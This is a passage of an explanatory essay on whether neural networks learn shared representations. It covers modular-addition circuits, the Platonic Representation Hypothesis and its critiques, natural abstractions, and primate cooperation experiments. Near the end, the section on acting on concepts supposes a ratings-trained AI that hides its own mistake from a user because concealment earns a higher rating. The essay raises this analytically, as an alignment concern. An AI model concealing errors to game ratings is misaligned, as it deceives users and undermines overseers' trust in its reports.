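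Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in 2023 in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which weights each input based on the others. Attention can multiply two quantities together, which both formulas require.

### Averaging points: the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second method, which averages the two points. The average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210°, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, the sum of the two original angles, so the answer can be found from the direction of the average.

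The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the straight line between them. If both inputs are the same number, the midpoint is on the rim, and it moves closer to the centre as the inputs get further apart on the circle. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For 8 and 6, that is the cosine of 30°, or 0.87. Other pairs that add up to 2 on the clock can give different distances.

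| Sum (mod 12) | Angle between the inputs | Direction of the average | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 3 + 11 | 120° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 180° | none | 0 |

All these averages lie on one line through the centre, at either 30° or 210°. Each possible answer has its own line and a pair of opposite slices around it, hence the name.

To read off the slice, the network has to double the angle, which it can do without multiplying. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Applied to the average of 8 and 6, this gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°, close enough to 60° for 2 to score higher than 1 or 3. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation. They can compute absolute values easily because their basic units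 pass on positive numbers and block negative ones.

The method fails for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 4 and 10 and 1 and 7 both average to the centre, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 8. Networks get round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. In one network with a modulus of 59, successive numbers were 17 places apart on one circle and 3 on another. This spacing is the circle's frequency.

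### Switching a network from one method to the other

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give every input the same weight. Both learned the task perfectly. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza method predicts. When the researchers isolated a single circle in that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

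They also damaged the networks by removing all but a few circles. With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and it got none right when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, while the standard transformer still got everything right. Errors under difficult conditions revealed a difference between the networks that their normal performance did not, as with Marr and Poggio's theories of depth vision.

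The researchers then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly used the pizza and those with a lot mostly used the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks, which have more units in each layer, needed a higher proportion of ordinary attention to switch to the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the layers that suit the pizza more than it does attention. Some networks may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

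Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The test for circularity was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but in others the numbers lay along lines or looping curves. Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later study.

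If a small change in design could produce a different algorithm for such a simple task, researchers seemed unlikely to find universal circuits in larger networks.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to split a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones.

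Since 12 is 3 times 4, we can work out 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock from remainders. Divided by 3, 8 and 6 leave 2 and 0, so the answer must leave 2. Divided by 4, they leave 0 and 2, so the answer must again leave 2. The numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 meet the first condition, and 2, 6 and 10 meet the second, so the answer is 2. Mathematicians call each of these sets a coset. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a unique answer when the divisors, here 3 and 4, have no common factor greater than 1.

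A neuron (one of the network's units) can represent a coset if its response rises and falls as a regular wave. If the modulus is 66 and the wave completes 11 cycles as the input goes from 0 to 66, the wave repeats every six numbers. The neuron therefore responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset.

Because 67 is prime, no exact split is possible with that modulus. A neuron with 11 cycles responds almost as strongly to 6 as to 0, slightly less to 12, and less again to 18. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. They proved that if first-layer neurons respond in simple waves, each is active only on an approximate coset.

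The network needs several waves to identify the answer, because a single wave can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one. With a modulus of 67, a wave with 11 cycles gives the right answer a score of 1 and an answer that is off by 6 a score of 0.996. A wave with 5 cycles gives the same two answers 1 and −0.95, so the combined scores are 2 for the right answer and only 0.05 for the wrong one. As in the theorem, the network narrows down the candidates by combining conditions, but here a candidate can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

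The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose we choose frequencies at random and want at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10 per cent below the maximum. McCracken and colleagues' formula shows that four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and eight for a modulus of 5,900. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

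To test this, the researchers trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. In the simpler networks, the researchers could replace every neuron's actual response with an ideal wave and keep perfect accuracy. The later layers of transformers needed an additional kind of wave that depends directly on a + b, the quantity the clock computes. With a modulus of 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

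That preference is good evidence for the theory, since neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm predicts it. But McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever the modulus allowed it. They found that networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, alongside others that did not, so they widened the theory from cosets to approximate cosets. A theory widened to fit exceptions may rule out very little, so it matters that the logarithmic prediction could have failed.

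McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level. That seems too high, since all networks that add correctly solve the same computational problem and so trivially agree at that level. Their theory describes intermediate steps, so it is better seen as a coarse description of an algorithm. They also compare it to a standard graph-search method, which stays the same whether the programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list.

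### Discs and doughnuts

In December 2025 an overlapping group went further. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They studied the shape that the activity of a group of neurons with the same frequency traces out as the inputs vary. Each first-layer neuron responds with one wave for the first input and another for the second. They proved that if the two waves always peak at the same number, the group's activity forms a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the peaks are unrelated, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

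They trained several hundred networks of four designs. Standard transformers, which were supposed to learn the clock, mostly formed the same disc as transformers with fixed attention, and so did simpler networks that add the two embeddings at the start. Two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type, also formed discs. Only networks that keep the two embeddings side by side formed a torus.

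Adding the coordinates of the two inputs projects a torus onto a flat disc. In later layers, the activity of all four designs moved towards a circle, which represents the answer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the networks carry out the same geometric transformation in different ways, and that Zhong's networks are no longer a counterexample to universality.

The shape of the first layer supports them, but their claim that the two kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm is too strong. Their own statistical tests showed small, reliable differences in where the neurons' responses peak. One of Zhong's measures, which compares how sensitive the scores are to each input, still differed greatly between the two groups on average, although it could not classify every network. They also found that some neurons in standard transformers respond directly to a + b. So the multiplication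 that defines the clock occurs in these networks, though only weakly in the first layer.

### The same networks, alike and different

Both groups' measurements can be right, because they describe the networks at different grains.

| What one compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers | All the same |
| Overall strategy | Several waves narrow down the candidates in all the designs tested |
| Shape of first-layer activity | The same for the clock and pizza transformers, different for the network that keeps its inputs separate |
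| Effect of the difference between inputs on the scores | Different on average for the clock and pizza transformers, with much overlap |
| Frequency of a particular neuron | Varies from one training run to the next |

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the last row in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on a modulus of 23. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. Several frequencies compete inside each neuron during training, and the one that happened to start out strongest and best aligned wins. Retraining from new random numbers would therefore produce waves again but distribute the frequencies differently among the neurons.

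Networks can also be compared at other levels of detail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the universality hypothesis has no working definition and proposes one. Under this definition, two networks have the same features if rotating one network's internal coordinates makes its features line up with the other's. Networks can meet this definition even if their individual numbers are very different.

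The choice of coordinates can also hide a network's method. Researchers who looked for a few dominant frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication found that the networks used every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network in coordinates suited to multiplication and describes a method like the clock. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents, so a network can treat multiplication as addition.

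### When a coarse description explains something

Any two networks match if we describe them vaguely enough. A similar problem arises when researchers test whether a network follows an algorithm, which they often do by looking for a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found perfect matches in language models with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task. A match is therefore informative only if there are limits on the translation.

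Limits do not guarantee a single answer, either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different algorithms fitted the same network perfectly by the usual criteria. The question "clock or pizza?" may therefore have more than one correct answer even for a single network.

Still, some coarse groupings reflect real differences. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sorted the list first, and two counted to detect duplicates. They made a hundred variants of each method and scored the similarity of the networks' internal representations on a scale from 0 to 1. The different sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with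 the counting methods. The score did not depend on anyone labelling the methods as sorting or counting, so the difference between the two groups was not just a matter of description.

A coarse description explains something if it could be false of a network that gets every answer right, and if it predicts facts that finer descriptions leave out. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem meets both conditions, at least in part. Some successful one-layer networks, those without trainable embeddings, do not fit its logarithmic rule and instead use about half as many frequencies as the modulus (29 for a modulus of 59). McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number so sharply. The theory also predicts the preference for exact cosets. However, the finer distinction between clock and pizza is more useful for predicting which sums a damaged network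 will get wrong.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) helps explain why networks would converge on the circle. It compares the circle with a general-purpose arrangement that spreads the answers as far apart as possible. For 97 possible answers, that arrangement takes 96 dimensions, while a circle takes two. Training usually includes a penalty on large internal numbers. The circle reduces this penalty by an amount that grows with the number of answers, while the benefit of spreading the answers further apart does not grow. Above a certain penalty strength, the circle is therefore the better solution. This resembles Minsky's argument from economy but calculates the advantage, although part of the proof assumes that the output layer has already settled into two dimensions.

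Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, place more emphasis on the rules of addition. Changing the order of the inputs doesn't change the sum, and neither does grouping three inputs differently. Their networks first memorised the training examples and began to get new sums right only once their answers largely followed these rules. The circular arrangement became clear later. A network trained without the penalty still reached perfect accuracy, so the penalty may do more to make the solution tidy than to help the network find one. On either account, the networks converge because of the structure of the task and the pressures of training, and a system under other pressures might not.

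### From one right answer to open-ended tasks

The question "What month is six months after August?" can be written as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on how the language model Llama-3.1-8B handles such questions. The model uses the same base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as it does for ordinary addition.

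A small network trained on only one modulus has no method to reuse from other problems, whereas a language model that must also add prices and dates can adapt one method to many problems. The language model's preference for base 10 probably also comes from the way people write numbers. The small networks are therefore weak evidence about which method a more general system will use, even for the same sum.

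These networks are even weaker evidence about tasks without a single right answer. Modular addition has exactly one right answer for each input, and its symmetries rule out most ways of finding it. But two people who are equally good at comforting a friend may say quite different things, so whether they have the same ability depends on how finely we define it, even before we compare their methods. Even for modular addition, careful researchers with full access to networks of a few hundred neurons still disagree about whether two such networks add in the same way.

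The small networks are no evidence about motivation, because training rewarded correct sums and left no room for different final goals.

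## Large image and language models: do their representations converge?

Researchers can work out most of the steps by which a small network adds hours on a clock, but they can't yet do this for a network that recognises photographs or writes essays. They can still compare the representations of two large networks by testing whether both treat the same things as similar. The universality hypothesis predicted that networks would share circuits. Since 2024, researchers have debated a related hypothesis, that representations grow more alike as networks become more capable, even when one network learned from pictures and the other from text.

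### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects on a wall. A photograph of a horse and the caption "a horse in a field" are like two shadows of the same scene, so a network that learns enough from either images or text should arrive at much the same model of the world.

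They suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the generality of the tasks. A network that only has to tell horses from buses could just check for wheels, but one that must also name breeds and judge distances has fewer workable options. The second is capacity, since a larger network is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. The third is a bias towards simple solutions, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks. Without this bias, extra capacity might just let networks differ in more elaborate ways. Minsky similarly claimed that every search finds the simplest ideas first.

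Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an idealised network that learns which observations tend to occur close together. After enough training, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose horses appear in 10 per cent of scenes, saddles in 10 per cent, and both in 2 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 per cent, so the ratio is 2 and the similarity is log 2. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and for text, and both networks would learn the same similarities.

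Colours fit this prediction fairly well. Statistics on which colours occur together in pictures give roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, and so do statistics on which colour words occur together in text. But real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech.

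### Two measures of similarity

To compare an image model with a language model, researchers give the image model a set of pictures and the language model their captions. Each model turns each item into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The two models' spaces have different coordinates, so researchers compare how the items relate to one another within each space.

Huh and colleagues relied on a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, it takes the k nearest items in each model and calculates the share that the two models have in common. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2.

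| Item | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | zebra, tiger | zebra, cat | 0.5 |
| Zebra | horse, tiger | horse, tiger | 1 |
| Cat | tiger, horse | tiger, horse | 1 |
| Tiger | cat, zebra | cat, zebra | 1 |
| Bus | horse, zebra | horse, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.8, which is less impressive than it sounds because each item has only four possible neighbours. Two models that picked neighbours at random would score 0.5 on average. For n items, the chance score is k/(n − 1).

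Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all the similarities into account. For each model, researchers make a table of the similarity between every pair of items and shift the values so that every row and column averages zero. If A and B are the two tables, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items i and j. The result works like a correlation between the tables. It is 1 if they are proportional and near 0 if they have nothing in common. If the language model placed the bus twice as far from every animal, the neighbour lists above would stay the same but CKA would change. Neighbour overlap therefore tests who is near whom, and CKA tests the overall geometry.

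Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models with one another. Those that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared image models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and found that the better the language model, the more nearest neighbours each item had in common across the two models, on average. The highest overlap was only 0.16, meaning that an item shared an average of 1.6 of its ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

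### Scores that rise with size alone

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of an image model with a language model. They showed that larger models can get higher scores even if their representations are unrelated.

One reason is width, the number of values a model uses to represent each item. Suppose one model represents each of n items with d₁ random numbers and another uses d₂. Each of the first model's numbers will be slightly correlated with each of the second's by chance, and CKA adds up the squares of these correlations over all d₁ × d₂ pairs. The expected total is d₁d₂/(n − 1) when the numbers have unit variance. Even after CKA's scaling, the chance score grows with the ratio of width to the number of items, which reached 8 in some of the comparisons.

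The other reason is the search over layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Deeper models give more pairs, which raises the highest chance score further.

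To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that a picture of a horse might be paired with a caption about a bus, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that a score would exceed by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is (raw score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

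The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance affects this measure much less, because the overlap expected by chance, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, does not depend on a model's width. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.01.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic version because two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The 0.85 means that overlap rises steadily with capability, but the overlap itself could still be small.

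*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that the pattern arises because models describe each item by a small set of attributes. A horse and a zebra, for example, might share hooves and a mane. If two models detect the same attributes but weight them differently, they will largely agree on which items are close but not on how close. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random numbers are a good guide to real representations, which are highly structured. A wider model can keep its attributes more distinct, so some of the increase in similarity with width may be genuine.

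### How local the neighbourhoods are

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1 per cent of the collection, so comparing them is a rather coarse test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested finer distinctions by adding more items. As the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car as a car's nearest neighbour. In a large one, the image model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

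When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 per cent of the items as the collection grew, the overlap remained stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so what short captions leave out doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also tested 55 language models. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the original trend.

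In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raised a different objection, that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. For the five items above, it would have four links. The share of links that two models had in common rose with capability even after correction. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match, and the same happened with neighbour overlap. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

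In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the tree is a less global measure than it seems. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those the models shared. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links increased with model size.

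They also found a problem with Gröger and colleagues' correction. Its threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match. If the highest chance score grows faster with model size than the real match does, the correction can remove a genuine trend. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

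| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers chose the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. Convergence of the overall geometry is still an open question, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and scaling the numbers differently beforehand turned one BLOOMZ trend from 0.70 to −1.00. The same change reversed the trend in neighbour overlap, from 0.84 to −0.92, so the evidence for local convergence depends more on technical choices than the steady 0.85 suggests.

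Part of the disagreement is about which differences between representations should count. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. If they allow almost any stretching of one space to fit the other, representations of a small sample will match almost automatically, but if they require identical distances, models of different designs will generally fail to match. Between these extremes, the best-supported claim is that image and language models group things into similar broad categories, well above chance, but there is little evidence that they share finer distinctions.

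### Models and brains

Huh and colleagues expected the convergence to extend to brains, because brains also have to extract structure from the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. Most gave people and a model the same material, such as a story, and then fitted a linear formula to predict the scans from the model's internal numbers. The model's "brain score" measures how closely these predictions match the scans.

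The reviewers conclude that the evidence broadly supports the hypothesis, since larger and more capable models tend to score higher. But in one of the studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. After they subtracted what the untrained models could predict, the larger models' advantage shrank or even reversed. A wider model gives the formula more numbers to work with, so width can inflate brain scores much as it inflates CKA. In another study, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, scored almost as high as models trained on billions. If brain scores measured progress towards a shared model of reality, the extra training should have helped more.

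*The Platonic Brain* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether separately trained models of electrical brain recordings converge with one another.

### What the shared structure represents

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, July 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity scores cannot determine what a network's internal states are about. The argument is based on a puzzle that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state becomes active whenever a dog appears, and also when a horse appears in poor light. The state might represent dogs, and be wrong when the horse activates it, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be correct. The similarity score between two networks with this state would be the same in either case.

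One reply, teleosemantics, is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from its evolutionary history. Neural networks have no such history, so Landau and Keren turn to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that learning can also give a state its function. On this view, to determine what a state represents, researchers have to find out how the rest of the network uses it and when that use leads to success or failure.

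This is a good objection to the claim that networks are discovering reality itself. It is weaker against the more modest claim that they learn similar statistical patterns, which Landau and Keren accept as a possible reading of the hypothesis.

### Shared designs, data and authors

Large models are far from independent, and many share the transformer design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the similarity between language models, measured by CKA, fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their design and the input text. Trained models might still resemble each other for different and more interesting reasons, but a high score alone is no evidence that they learned the same thing.

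*Convergence Without Understanding* concludes that language models encode their input in similar ways but reason differently. It compares them to mammals, which have similar cells for detecting edges but plan and act in very different ways. The comparison also illustrates the problem of independence, because mammals inherited their visual cortex from a common ancestor. Their edge detectors may be similar for that reason, rather than because they evolved independently.

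The models also learn from much the same data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text models agree more closely about common words than about rare ones. This would happen if more data brings each model closer to the truth, but also if the models were trained on more of the same sentences.

Human influence on the training data is harder to remove. Even an image model that never sees a caption learns from photographs that people chose to take, in which the subject, such as a horse, is usually centered and in focus, so the data already reflect human categories. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for humanlike performance and prefer designs that suit the available chips. Models could converge for these reasons even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible.

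The comparison between image and language models is the most informative one, because the two kinds of model at least receive different input, but it also shows the least detailed similarity. In the collections of millions of items, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs of image models and pairs of language models, but fell almost to zero for mixed pairs. Among crows, monkeys and octopuses, similarities are also less detailed between more distantly related animals. A stronger test would use models trained on recordings that nobody had selected or described, such as years of sound from an unattended underwater microphone.

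### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has an argument for shared concepts that does not depend on shared authors. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world favours certain concepts, so many different minds will end up using them. His 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* uses trees as an example. A complete description of a tree would include the position of every molecule, but almost none of this detail affects anything far away, because random disturbances in between wipe it out. Only a short summary remains, such as the tree's kind, size and shape. A mind with limited resources that has to predict distant things benefits from storing this summary. Wentworth notes that many networks trained only to predict have a simple internal feature that responds to trees.

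Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one mind can be sure that its concept can be translated into another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two distant portions of a gas, X₁ and X₂, but may use different concepts. Alice uses temperature, T, which meets two conditions.

Redundancy: T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) · P(X₂ | T)

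Redundancy means Alice could work out the temperature from either portion alone. Mediation means that once she knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about one portion from the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's concept satisfies both conditions, she can compute it from any concept of Bob's that satisfies mediation. This works because both portions carry the information about temperature, and Bob's concept has to contain everything the two portions have in common. They also proved that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. Bob's concept could be a complete description of X₁, or of X₂, so Alice's has to be computable from either portion alone.

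The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly met. But it requires the two agents to make the same predictions, and for many sets of observations no concept meets the conditions. It also doesn't guarantee that the translation between the agents' concepts is simple. Bob's complete description of X₁ determines the temperature without containing anything that looks like a thermometer reading, and Sutter and colleagues' proof about arbitrarily complicated translations is a reason not to rely on matches that need them.

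Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' results as evidence that networks largely share their internal concepts. The later studies support this more for broad categories such as "tree" than for fine distinctions. Networks that share concepts with one another also need not share them with people, since, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out, many networks could have a representation in common that makes no sense to a human.

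### From having a concept to acting on it

Wentworth hoped that human values might be among the concepts that AI systems learn by default. Evolution put values together from many separate impulses, but a tree is just as untidy inside, and "tree" is still a useful concept. In *Alignment By Default*, he gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. He now thinks it very likely that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values themselves.

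Even if the original claim is right, it concerns representation, not motivation. A system that predicts people well will probably represent what they want, even if it pursues something else. A swindler, for example, needs an accurate idea of what the victim values but doesn't have to share those values. To conclude that the system shares people's values, we need the further premise that training leads it to pursue what they value. Some philosophers think that anyone who truly understands a moral concept is motivated by it, but others deny this, and predicting what people value may not require that kind of understanding.

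Wentworth accounted for this step. He put the chance that further training would make a system pursue human values at only 10 to 20 per cent, assuming it has a simple representation of them. Multiplying this by the 70 per cent chance of such a representation gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10 per cent.

His main reason for doubt is that developers can't reward a system directly for serving human values, so they have to use a substitute, such as ratings from people. Suppose a system has made a mistake and predicts that admitting it would be worth 8 out of 10 to the user but earn a rating of 6, while hiding it would be worth 2 but earn a 9. A system that pursues the user's good will admit the mistake, and one that pursues ratings will hide it. Yet the two systems could make the same predictions using the same concepts, so every measure of how similar their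 concepts are could give a perfect score.

Wentworth hoped that a system that already has a concept of human values would use it as a convenient way to get good ratings, and so come to pursue the values themselves. For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how the raters behave. He admitted that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. A system that can model human values can probably model raters too, and a system that learns to predict raters accurately will earn higher ratings than one that sincerely tries to help.

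Landau and Keren's advice to study how a network uses its representations is therefore even more important for motives than for meaning. Researchers could alter a network's representation of human values and see whether its choices change. If its choices stay the same, the representation probably isn't guiding them. But a change wouldn't show that the network's goal is to act on human values, because a system whose only goal is high ratings would also use its concept of human values to predict what raters will like.

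## Generous and indifferent animals: motives that follow a way of life

Charles Darwin thought that two species could be equally intelligent, each have a conscience, and still disagree about what is right. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect came close to ours, though he did not expect it to be the same as ours. If people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

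Here Darwin claims that intelligence combined with social instincts produces a conscience, meaning a capacity to judge one's own conduct, and that the way of life behind those instincts determines what the conscience approves of. He did not claim that intelligence alone produces a conscience, so a clever solitary animal might have none.

Biologists can compare related animals that raise their young in different ways. Marmosets, small South American monkeys, live in family groups whose members all help to carry and feed the infants, a system called cooperative breeding. Chimpanzee mothers get far less help. The cooperative breeding hypothesis is that animals that raise their young cooperatively evolve a greater readiness to help others, even unasked and with no direct gain. If Darwin was right, this readiness should depend more on how a species raises its young than on how intelligent it is.

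### A test in which the giver gets nothing

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, measured this readiness with the group service test. A board outside the cage has a handle at one end and a food bowl at the other, more than two arm's lengths away. An animal that pulls the handle brings the food within reach of the rest of its group. The board slides back when the animal lets go, so it cannot pull the handle and then run round to take the food itself. To feed another animal, it has to leave the place nearest the food and hold the handle until the other has eaten.

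An animal might pull the handle for reasons unrelated to the others, so the researchers added a check for each reason.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The animal expects to get the food itself | Only the last two of five test sessions count, after hundreds of trials in which pulling has earned it nothing |
| It likes playing with the handle | In some sessions the bowl is empty, and the experimenter taps it with a stick to draw attention to it |
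| The sight of food makes it pull | In later sessions a fine mesh keeps everyone from the food |

A low score could also mean that the animals are full or bored. The experimenter checks for this after every five trials by putting food beside the handle, where the animal that pulls can take it. If the animals still take this food but stop pulling for others, they are still interested in eating.

### Fifteen primate species

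Burkart and colleagues gave the test to 24 groups from 15 species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and three groups of kindergarten children aged four to seven. They then compared possible predictors of how much food each species delivered. One was the amount of care that infants receive from anyone other than the mother, including the father. They scored each predictor with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which is lower when a statistical model fits the data better and higher when it has more parameters. The table gives each predictor's distance from the best (lowest) score.

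| Predictor | Distance without humans | Distance with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared care of young | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly a group divides food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and rejoin (a stand-in for self-control) | 23.8 | 29.4 |

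If two models have the same number of parameters, a distance of D means that the better one makes the data exp(D/2) times as probable. With humans excluded, the shared-care model therefore makes the data about 3,000 times as probable as the pair-bond model does, and about 21,000 times as probable as the brain-size model does. When brain size was the only predictor, larger-brained monkeys and apes gave slightly less, but this effect disappeared once the model included shared care. The children gave about as much as the trend in the other primates predicted for a species with humans' level of shared care.

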